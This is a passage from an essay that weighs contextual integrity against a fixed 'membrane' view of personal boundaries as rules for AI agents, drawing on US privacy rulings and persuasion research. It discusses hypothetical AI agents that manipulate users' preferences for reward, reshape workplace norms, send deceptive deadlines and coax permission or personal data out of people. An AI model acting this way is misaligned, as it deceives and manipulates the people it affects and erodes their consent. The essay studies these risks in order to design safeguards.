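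The hardest cases concern information that somebody else already holds. In the 1970s the Court decided that people had no reasonable expectation of privacy in records they had voluntarily given to a bank or telephone company. This *third-party doctrine* resembles Critch's zero for the clinic's disclosure, because in both cases protection ends once the information has left the person. In *Carpenter*, the Court refused to apply the doctrine to location records from wireless carriers because people carry their phones almost everywhere and, in its view, don't truly "share" their movements by doing so.

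The Supreme Court decided *Chatrie* on 29 June 2026. Police investigating a bank robbery had obtained a warrant that required Google to provide data on every phone within 150 metres of the bank during one hour. Google first gave them anonymised data for 19 devices, then two hours of movements for nine of them, including movements outside the area, and finally the names of three users, including Okello Chatrie. The Court held that the police had conducted a search.

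The government had argued that two hours of movements reveal little, and that a single visit to a doctor's office doesn't disclose the reason for it. Kagan answered that even a short record can expose a trip to a psychiatrist, and that the Amendment applies before an intrusion has gone too far. Ana's Thursday appointments illustrate Kagan's point. The government also argued that Chatrie had chosen to turn on Google's location service. Kagan noted that Google prompted users repeatedly and warned some that their phones would not "work correctly" without it. Google did not explain in the prompts how often or how precisely it would record users' locations. A simple boundary protocol would have accepted the formal permission, but the majority examined how Google had obtained it.

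Six justices agreed that there had been a search. Four of them joined Kagan's opinion, while Neil Gorsuch reached the same result by relying on property. He regarded Chatrie's location history as one of Chatrie's "effects" because Chatrie could edit, export and delete it. In Gorsuch's view, Chatrie did not give it up by storing it with Google, just as a driver does not give up a car by handing the keys to a valet. The disagreement between Gorsuch and Kagan closely resembles the one between Thomson and Scanlon. Gorsuch derives the protection from ownership, and Kagan replies that property law often matches expectations of privacy because it helps to shape them.

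After the ruling, the Court of Appeals must still decide whether the warrant in Chatrie's case was valid, and may allow the evidence because the police relied on the warrant in good faith. Fritze (2026), in *Police must obtain a warrant when seeking sweep of cellphone location data*, describes the decision as relatively limited. Samuel Alito, one of three dissenters, predicted that it would cause "seismic waves" in the law but would not change the outcome of the case. Google had already moved location histories onto users' devices in July 2025, and told the Court that it could no longer answer such warrants for that data.

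A rule that required an act to meet only one of the two tests would cover more of Ana's cases than either test alone, at least where the government is involved. A border officer who fastened a headset to her head would be intruding on her person, even in a country where everyone expected it. Police who took her diagnosis from the clinic's files might breach her expectations without touching her or anything she owns. But more acts would count as searches, including many that ought to go ahead, so more would have to be decided at the second stage. That stage may not work well at a border, where US law allows routine searches without a warrant.

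Gorsuch complains that nobody knows whether the expectations test concerns the privacy people actually expect or the privacy they *should* expect. If it concerns actual expectations, a government could weaken the protection by convincing people that it reads everyone's messages. If it concerns what people should expect, judges have to decide how much privacy people deserve, and the legality of a remote scanner that never touched Ana would depend on their opinions.

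## What a boundary-respecting AI would need, and whether a combination is coherent

A court can take months to decide whether someone crossed a line. The clinic's agent has to decide before it answers a message, and the employer's agent may do better if the line lies somewhere else. A conception of boundaries that such agents could use would have to meet at least five requirements:

1. The agent can identify the boundary.
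2. The boundary covers flows that nobody foresaw.
3. It allows crossings that the person welcomes.
4. The agent can't move it to suit itself.
5. Outsiders can check whether the agent complied.

### Finding the boundary

Contextual integrity works well where norms are familiar. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) found that AI models predicted norms more accurately than individual people did on the same scenarios. So the clinic's agent may well predict what a doctor can tell an employer as reliably as the receptionist would.

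Most of the norms an AI knows, however, are norms for people. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) asked participants to judge decisions in the Dictator Game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has to take what is offered. Participants judged the same split most appropriate whether a person or a language model made the decision, but they judged eight of the eleven possible splits less appropriate when the model chose them. The experiment was about money, but a patient might similarly accept a phone call from the receptionist to her employer and object to the same call from software. In that case, an agent that had learned the receptionist's norms perfectly would still be wrong about which norms apply to it.

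The fixed membrane doesn't depend on who is acting, but finding it in real-world data is still only a hope. In *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, Lakin recalls asking a researcher whether methods for inferring causes from data could find agents in the real world, and getting little more than a "possibly". For everyday purposes, an agent can assume that Ana ends at her skin, but it is then relying on a boundary that a person identified.

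### Flows nobody foresaw

The membrane has an advantage with new ways of getting information out of a person, because nobody has to write a norm first. Critch's formula for exfiltration applies to a sensor invented next year as well as it does to a brain scanner.

But many unforeseen flows start from data someone already holds. *The 8th PrivaCI Symposium Report* (Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider, 2026) summarises a talk about a medical AI model that combines signals from several sensors to diagnose sleep problems. The speakers worried that an insurer might later use such a model to assess risk. The sleepers' data would have left their bodies years earlier, perhaps with their full agreement, so the insurer's use would involve no exfiltration. Under contextual integrity, it would at least be a new flow that someone has to evaluate.

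Someone has to notice when information moves between contexts, though. In another study at the symposium, Zihao Huang and Quinn Waeiss examined 52 research proposals that had gone through an ethics review at Stanford. Only 19 discussed privacy. Of the 23 distinct information flows Huang and Waeiss identified, 17 carried information from one context into another. If researchers writing for an ethics panel overlook such flows, an agent that relies on people to report them will miss many.

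AI also produces kinds of information that older norms weren't made to handle. Alexis Shore Ingber and Nazanin Andalibi surveyed 598 people about what an AI infers or predicts about someone. Participants found it more appropriate to pass on an inference about the person's present than a prediction about the distant future. Suppose the clinic's software predicts that Ana will be depressed again in five years. Nissenbaum's framework has no separate parameter for that time span, although one could include it in the type of information.

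### Crossings the person welcomes

Contextual integrity already makes room for welcome flows, while the fixed membrane needs an added rule about permission.

That rule also needs limits. A reader of *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* asked whether euthanasia would always violate a boundary if bodily boundaries rest on the continuation of life. On Critch's account, the patient's own decision rule may lead her to ask for euthanasia, which suggests that it would cross her boundary without violating it. But it would also end the system that the boundary helped to maintain, and the formulas don't determine whether that matters more than her request.

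Permission makes the membrane usable, but if Ana can open it by saying yes, an agent that can't get around it may still be able to get her to say yes.

### Norms the AI helps to write

An AI can start moving a boundary even without a hostile owner. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe a system that can turn a user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. Bob would hate this beforehand, so the system loses 100 points the first time it shows him the material. Afterwards he likes the material, and the system earns 100 points each time it shows him more. If the system scores each step by Bob's opinion at the time and plans more than two steps ahead, its best strategy is to convert him. For simple models with two possible sets of preferences, Carroll and colleagues prove that a long enough planning horizon makes it optimal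 to change a person if the changed person would give higher scores in the long run than the unchanged one ever could. Training an agent to earn approval for respecting boundaries could create the same incentive, because the agent might get more approval by making people want fewer boundaries.

Suppose the employer's agent writes the staff newsletter, drafts managers' emails and answers questions about company policy. For two years it keeps mentioning that good teams tell one another about their health, and eventually most employees do. The clinic's agent learns workplace norms partly from workplace writing, some of it produced by the employer's agent, and concludes that employers there normally know about illnesses.

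People have changed norms on purpose. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that governments and coordinated groups can do this, and that new laws sometimes preceded changes in informal norms about social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic. People are also more likely to adopt a norm that many others already follow, so change tends to gather momentum. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) lists ways AI could help change norms, such as consistently rewarding some behaviours, discouraging others through moderation and introducing new expectations about how people communicate. There is much less evidence that an AI's own wording has become a norm. *Technohybridism* (2026) argues that this may happen but presents it as a claim that still needs testing.

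People can use contextual integrity to criticise an illegitimate norm, but usually only after a departure from existing practice prompts them to examine it. If the employer asks for the number of sick days this year, the reasons next year and the diagnoses the year after, no request departs far from the practice before it. At the symposium, Noah Apthorpe, a computer scientist at Colgate University, described a related weakness he calls *context gaming*, in which organisations can shape people's expectations, for example through misleading interface design, until a questionable flow looks acceptable.

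People may also go along with a practice they have never accepted. Jake Chanenson and Marshini Chetty interviewed 19 high-school students about the software their schools make them use. About half were uneasy about tools that monitor them, but they could hardly refuse. An agent that inferred norms from their behaviour would conclude that they approved. Asking them might give a better answer. In Shore Ingber and Andalibi's survey, people who felt more resigned about their digital privacy rated the flow of AI-generated data as *less* appropriate. This is one survey, and the result surprised the researchers, but it suggests that people can give up resisting a practice without coming to think it is right.

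The membrane is much harder to remove by persuasion, because a change of opinion alone doesn't move it. An agent could still gain by influencing the choice of variables, so it shouldn't choose them. It could also change the causal facts, for instance by getting employees to wear sensors all day. But that would require detectable action, and if the membrane had a permission rule, the agent would have to ask.

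### Permission the AI talks people into

The best evidence on how easily an AI could get permission by asking comes from experiments on persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, chatted by text with a person or an AI trying to change their mind, without knowing which it was, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, world-championship debaters and professional fundraisers, some of whom could win £1,000 prizes.

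In the first two experiments, a conversation with the AI moved people about 14 points further than a neutral chat did. The AI beat the debaters by 6.0 points, and still beat them by 4.1 points after they had practised against it and seen what it would have written at key moments. It beat the fundraisers by 5.9 points.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children, a charity for which the fundraisers' firm had raised money for years. Compared with a neutral conversation, the fundraisers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. Donating is closer to what an agent would want from Ana than reporting an opinion is, because the participants had to give something up.

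Volume seems to explain most of the AI's advantage. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged about 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that the other party had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false.

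When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 to 1.9 points among those who replied, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving.

This decay is reassuring about norms but much less so about permission. An agent that wants to change what a whole company finds acceptable needs opinions to stay changed, and one conversation does little to achieve that, though these experiments did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. Permission takes only a moment to give. If Ana agrees to a scan at the end of a persuasive chat and regrets it in spring, the employer already has the result.

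The experiments don't show that an AI could get consent to something as serious as a brain scan. The participants were paid volunteers who were talking to strangers and risked at most a pound. But an agent can ask more than once. Suppose Ana has a one-in-ten chance of agreeing to each request, independently of earlier requests. After twenty requests, the chance that she has agreed at least once is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A rule that accepts any yes regardless of earlier refusals therefore favours the more persistent party.

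An agent may also be able to get the information from her directly, without the permission. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, randomly assigned 502 people to different chatbots. The chatbots designed to elicit personal information got significantly more of it than ordinary ones. The most effective were sympathetic and supportive, and participants thought them hardly riskier than the ordinary chatbots. Because the participants typed everything themselves, none of this would count as exfiltration under Critch's formula.

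This supports the objection, made in a comment on Lakin's post, that closing side channels helps little if the official channels are enough for an attack. Lakin replied that the person inside is the only reliable guard, but the commenter doubted that people understand their own minds well enough for that. Even sealing oneself off would work only if the superintelligence outside cared enough to leave the sealed-off person running.

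The persuasion experiments support a weaker version of this objection. Moving opinions by 14 points on a 100-point scale is far from taking over someone's mind. But limiting the open channel was enough to eliminate the gap between the AI and the coached debaters, without blocking any side channel or improving the participants' judgement. A clinic or a regulator could likewise limit how many words an agent may send Ana, how fast it may answer and how often it may ask. Such a limit is crude because it treats advice and manipulation alike, and the restricted agent would still argue about as well as a champion debater. But it works without Ana having to detect manipulation.

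### Checking from outside

Outsiders can check contextual integrity fairly well when someone has written down the norms and logged the messages. They can see that the clinic's agent sent the word "depression" to the employer. They have more trouble seeing what the employer's agent inferred, or who receives data from a system with many parts. In Chanenson and Chetty's interviews, students using AI monitoring tools found it hard to tell who eventually saw their information.

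Compliance with the membrane is easy to check in crude cases, such as whether anyone put a headset on Ana. Estimating bits of exfiltration would take a detailed model of her, which might tell an inspector more about her than she wants any inspector to know.

Checking for manipulation has a similar drawback, because somebody has to read the conversation to find out how an agent got Ana's permission. Hackenburg and colleagues published 24 example transcripts but kept the rest private, partly because many contained personal data. An inspector's access to such conversations therefore needs its own norm, with a named recipient and a duty of confidentiality.

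Neither conception meets all five requirements alone. Contextual integrity better handles welcome flows and everything that happens after information has left a person. The membrane handles new sensors better and is much harder for an agent to shift. This is a reason to combine them if the combination is coherent, but three objections suggest that it isn't.

### Can one boundary depend on norms and not depend on them?

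The simplest objection is that the combination contradicts itself:

1. On the context-relative conception, whether a flow breaches Ana's boundary depends on social norms.
2. On the fixed-membrane conception, whether a flow breaches Ana's boundary doesn't depend on social norms.
3. A combination accepts both conceptions.
4. The same fact can't both depend on norms and not depend on them.
5. So the combination is contradictory.

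The argument is valid, but it uses "breaches" in two senses. In premise 1 it means that the flow wrongs Ana, and in premise 2, at least as Critch understands boundaries, it means that the flow crosses the membrane. Whether the surgeon's scalpel wrongs the patient depends on norms, but whether it passes through her skin doesn't. Someone can accept both statements without contradiction.

Sophia Wushanley, another speaker at the symposium, distinguished whether someone loses privacy from whether they are wronged. Suppose a doctor has to decide whether to warn people who may have caught a patient's disease. If privacy is just the appropriate flow of information, a justified warning doesn't reduce the patient's privacy. Wushanley suggested instead that privacy often restricts the flow of information, and that other values sometimes justify losing some privacy. On this view, a justified warning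 reduces the patient's privacy without wronging him.

The reply doesn't rescue every version of the two conceptions. Lakin defines a violation as infiltration, so for him the causal fact is already the wrong. That conflicts with contextual integrity, so a combination has to drop his definition. A defender of contextual integrity also has to give up the idea that a boundary consists only of norms.

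The combination is consistent as long as people choose the membrane first and don't change it for each flow they would like to allow. A critic could object that norms also help people choose where the membrane lies, for instance at Ana's skin or around her and her phone, so even whether information crosses it seems to depend on norms. But once the membrane is chosen, opinions about a particular flow don't change whether that flow crosses it.

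### What the membrane adds if norms decide

Separating crossings from wrongs invites a different objection:

1. In the combination, norms decide which crossings are wrong.
2. If norms decide that, anyone who knows the norms can work out which flows are wrong.
3. If the norms are enough to work this out, the membrane adds nothing.
4. So the membrane is redundant.

Premise 2 is false, because applying a norm usually requires facts. A speed limit determines which drivers are breaking the law, but the police still need to measure speeds. Applying a norm against taking information directly from someone's body similarly requires a way to tell when this is happening, and the membrane provides one even for signals that nobody has yet learned to interpret.

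A critic who accepts this could still describe the membrane as one more fact to consider when applying norms, like the recipient or the type of information. That description fits some combinations, including Benthall's causal models, but not one in which a crossing without permission counts as wrong even where custom allows it. Some verdicts would then contradict the accepted norms, so they could not be reached from knowledge of those norms alone.

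Using a second test also makes sense when the two tests fail for different reasons. Apthorpe argued for combining contextual integrity with *data minimisation* for this reason. Data minimisation is the principle in European privacy law that an organisation may use only the personal data it needs for its purpose. An organisation can game contextual integrity by shaping expectations, and data minimisation by claiming a purpose that needs a lot of data. Apthorpe regards these weaknesses as largely separate, so each test can catch problems that the other misses.

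The same reasoning applies to norms and membranes. Suppose norms miss 20% of wrongful flows and the membrane misses 60%. If the failures are unrelated, only 12% escape both, so even a poor second test would be worth having. The failures aren't entirely unrelated, however, since manipulation like the false midnight deadline escapes both tests.

### Permission and undue influence

The objection from circularity is the most serious:

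1. A crossing is acceptable only if the person has given valid permission.
2. Permission is valid only if nobody got it through undue influence.
3. Norms help to decide which influence is undue.
4. Norms have this authority only if people accept them without undue influence.
5. So people need to know which influence is undue before they can use norms to find out.

One could challenge premise 3 by defining undue influence causally, so that infiltration is always undue. If a device stimulates Ana's brain until she says yes, her permission is invalid whatever anyone's norms are. This avoids the circularity for such devices but not for the midnight message, which reaches her through her eyes.

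Another option is to let one version of the person judge the influence. Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards, several of which work like this. Relying on Ana's opinion *after* the conversation leaves the agent free to manipulate her into approving, while relying on her opinion *before* it may keep her stuck in her existing views. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on what a patient, Charlie, wants at the start. It encourages his unhealthy ideas at that point, even though he might have come to question them. Applied to a society, the same standard would preserve whatever customs people had when the AI arrived, including bad ones.

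A stricter standard allows an AI to influence someone only if every version of the person that could result would be at least as happy with the influence as with the AI doing nothing. This rules out converting Bob, because the original Bob objects, but it also rules out a great deal of help. If Ana, while depressed, thinks treatment is pointless and would resent anyone who talked her into it, her doctor's agent couldn't encourage her, however glad she would be later. In many of the examples that Carroll and colleagues study, only doing nothing meets this standard. They conclude that each of the eight standards either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious.

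They also doubt that a better formula would settle the matter. Bob's case is described by numbers for what he would like before and after a change. Replace the conspiracy theories with opera, which he dislikes until he has heard enough of it, and the numbers can stay the same even though the influence now looks harmless or even kind. We can't tell from the mathematics alone which story it describes. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran propose that AI developers aim to control how people's preferences develop. That is a useful change of target, but somebody still has to decide which developments are good.

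So premise 3 stands, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because people don't have to settle every question about influence at once. Nearly everyone can agree that a false deadline is an unfair way to get a signature, whether or not they want the employer to succeed. People can start from such cases, use them to judge less obvious ones, and correct their earlier judgements when the results look wrong. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic for a similar reason, since people generally manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences should count.

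An AI that takes part in this process can spoil it, so the combination needs rules about who decides. The agent that wants Ana's permission shouldn't judge whether that permission is valid, and she should have time to change her mind before anything irreversible happens. Persuasion faded over time in the experiments, which supports a waiting period, but Hackenburg and colleagues didn't measure opinions between the end of the conversation and the follow-up months later, so it isn't clear how long the wait should be. These precautions make it harder for an interested party to control the whole circle, though they don't remove it.

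### When norms and the membrane disagree

A combination also needs a rule for conflicts. Suppose a flow fails the norm test if it breaches a norm that people in the context really accept. If something crosses Ana's skin outside her perceptions and actions, the flow passes the membrane test if she has given permission and fails otherwise. If nothing crosses, the membrane test does not apply.

An agent could forbid a flow if either test fails, or only if both fail. It could also give one test priority and use the other only where the first doesn't apply. This combines the tests only because the one with priority doesn't always apply. If it did, the other would never affect the decision. If the membrane test has priority, it decides whenever something crosses the membrane, and norms decide the rest. If norms have priority, the membrane test decides only where no norm applies.

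The table applies these rules to seven cases. The first four are wrongs and the last three are welcome. Mistakes are in bold.

| Case | Norm test | Membrane test | Forbid if either fails | Forbid only if both fail | Membrane first | Norms first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic tells Ana's employer her diagnosis | fails | silent | forbids | **allows** | forbids | forbids |
| A border officer scans her thoughts where this is customary | passes | fails | forbids | **allows** | forbids | **allows** |
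| The employer's agent infers her depression from her behaviour | fails | silent | forbids | **allows** | forbids | forbids |
| The employer's agent sends everyone a false midnight deadline | silent | silent | **allows** | **allows** | **allows** | **allows** |
| A surgeon saves an unconscious stranger | passes | fails | **forbids** | allows | **forbids** | allows |
| A nurse reports a dangerous surgeon, against hospital custom | fails | silent | **forbids** | allows | **forbids** | **forbids** |
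| A doctor scans an unconscious woman who had asked for it, where only husbands may consent | fails | passes | **forbids** | allows | allows | **forbids** |

Forbidding a flow only if it fails both tests blocks no welcome flows, but it misses all four wrongs, including the clinic's disclosure. Putting norms first catches that disclosure and lets the surgeon operate, but it also lets any government that has made scanning customary read Ana's thoughts. Putting the membrane first catches the same wrongs as forbidding a flow if it fails either test, and it also respects the woman's written request.

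These seven cases are a small and biased sample, because most of them illustrate disagreements between the two conceptions. The four rules usually agree on ordinary flows. For example, they all allow Ana's doctor to ask a colleague for a second opinion and her friend to notice that she is unhappy.

The worst result of the membrane-first rule is that the stranger dies. An exception for emergencies would prevent this, but a government could also call its headsets an emergency measure. The exception should therefore cover only crossings that serve the person whose boundary is crossed, when nobody can ask her and she hasn't refused beforehand. The surgeon meets these conditions, but the border officer doesn't, because the scan serves the state and Ana is there to be asked. The nurse's case needs a different remedy. The norm test should allow customs to be judged by the purposes of their setting,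 since an analyst who judged the hospital's silence by the purposes of health care would find it illegitimate.

An AI also needs a rule for flows of information that no norm covers. When the two AI agents exchange unreadable profiles of Ana, no norm applies and nothing crosses her skin, so all four rules allow the exchange. An agent could instead hold back a new kind of flow until a person has looked at it. This would barely disrupt shift planning, because the agents can exchange a list of free hours in the meantime. It would not stop the midnight message, which is an old kind of flow with a lie in it. Preventing that message would require a separate rule against deception.

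The rules also differ in how easily an AI could manipulate its way past them. Suppose the employer wants to scan Ana's brain in a town where custom forbids it, and Ana doesn't want it either. The employer's agent has a 40% chance of changing the custom and a 30% chance of persuading Ana, and we assume the two are independent. If either test can forbid the scan, the agent has to do both, and its chance is 12%. If the scan is forbidden only when it fails both tests, the agent needs just one success, and its chance is 58%. With norms first its chance is 40%, and with the membrane first it is 30%. An agent that can do one will probably be good at the other too, so 12% is too low. But letting either test forbid a crossing is still the hardest rule to get around, and with the membrane first, the only safeguard is Ana's own resistance to persuasion.
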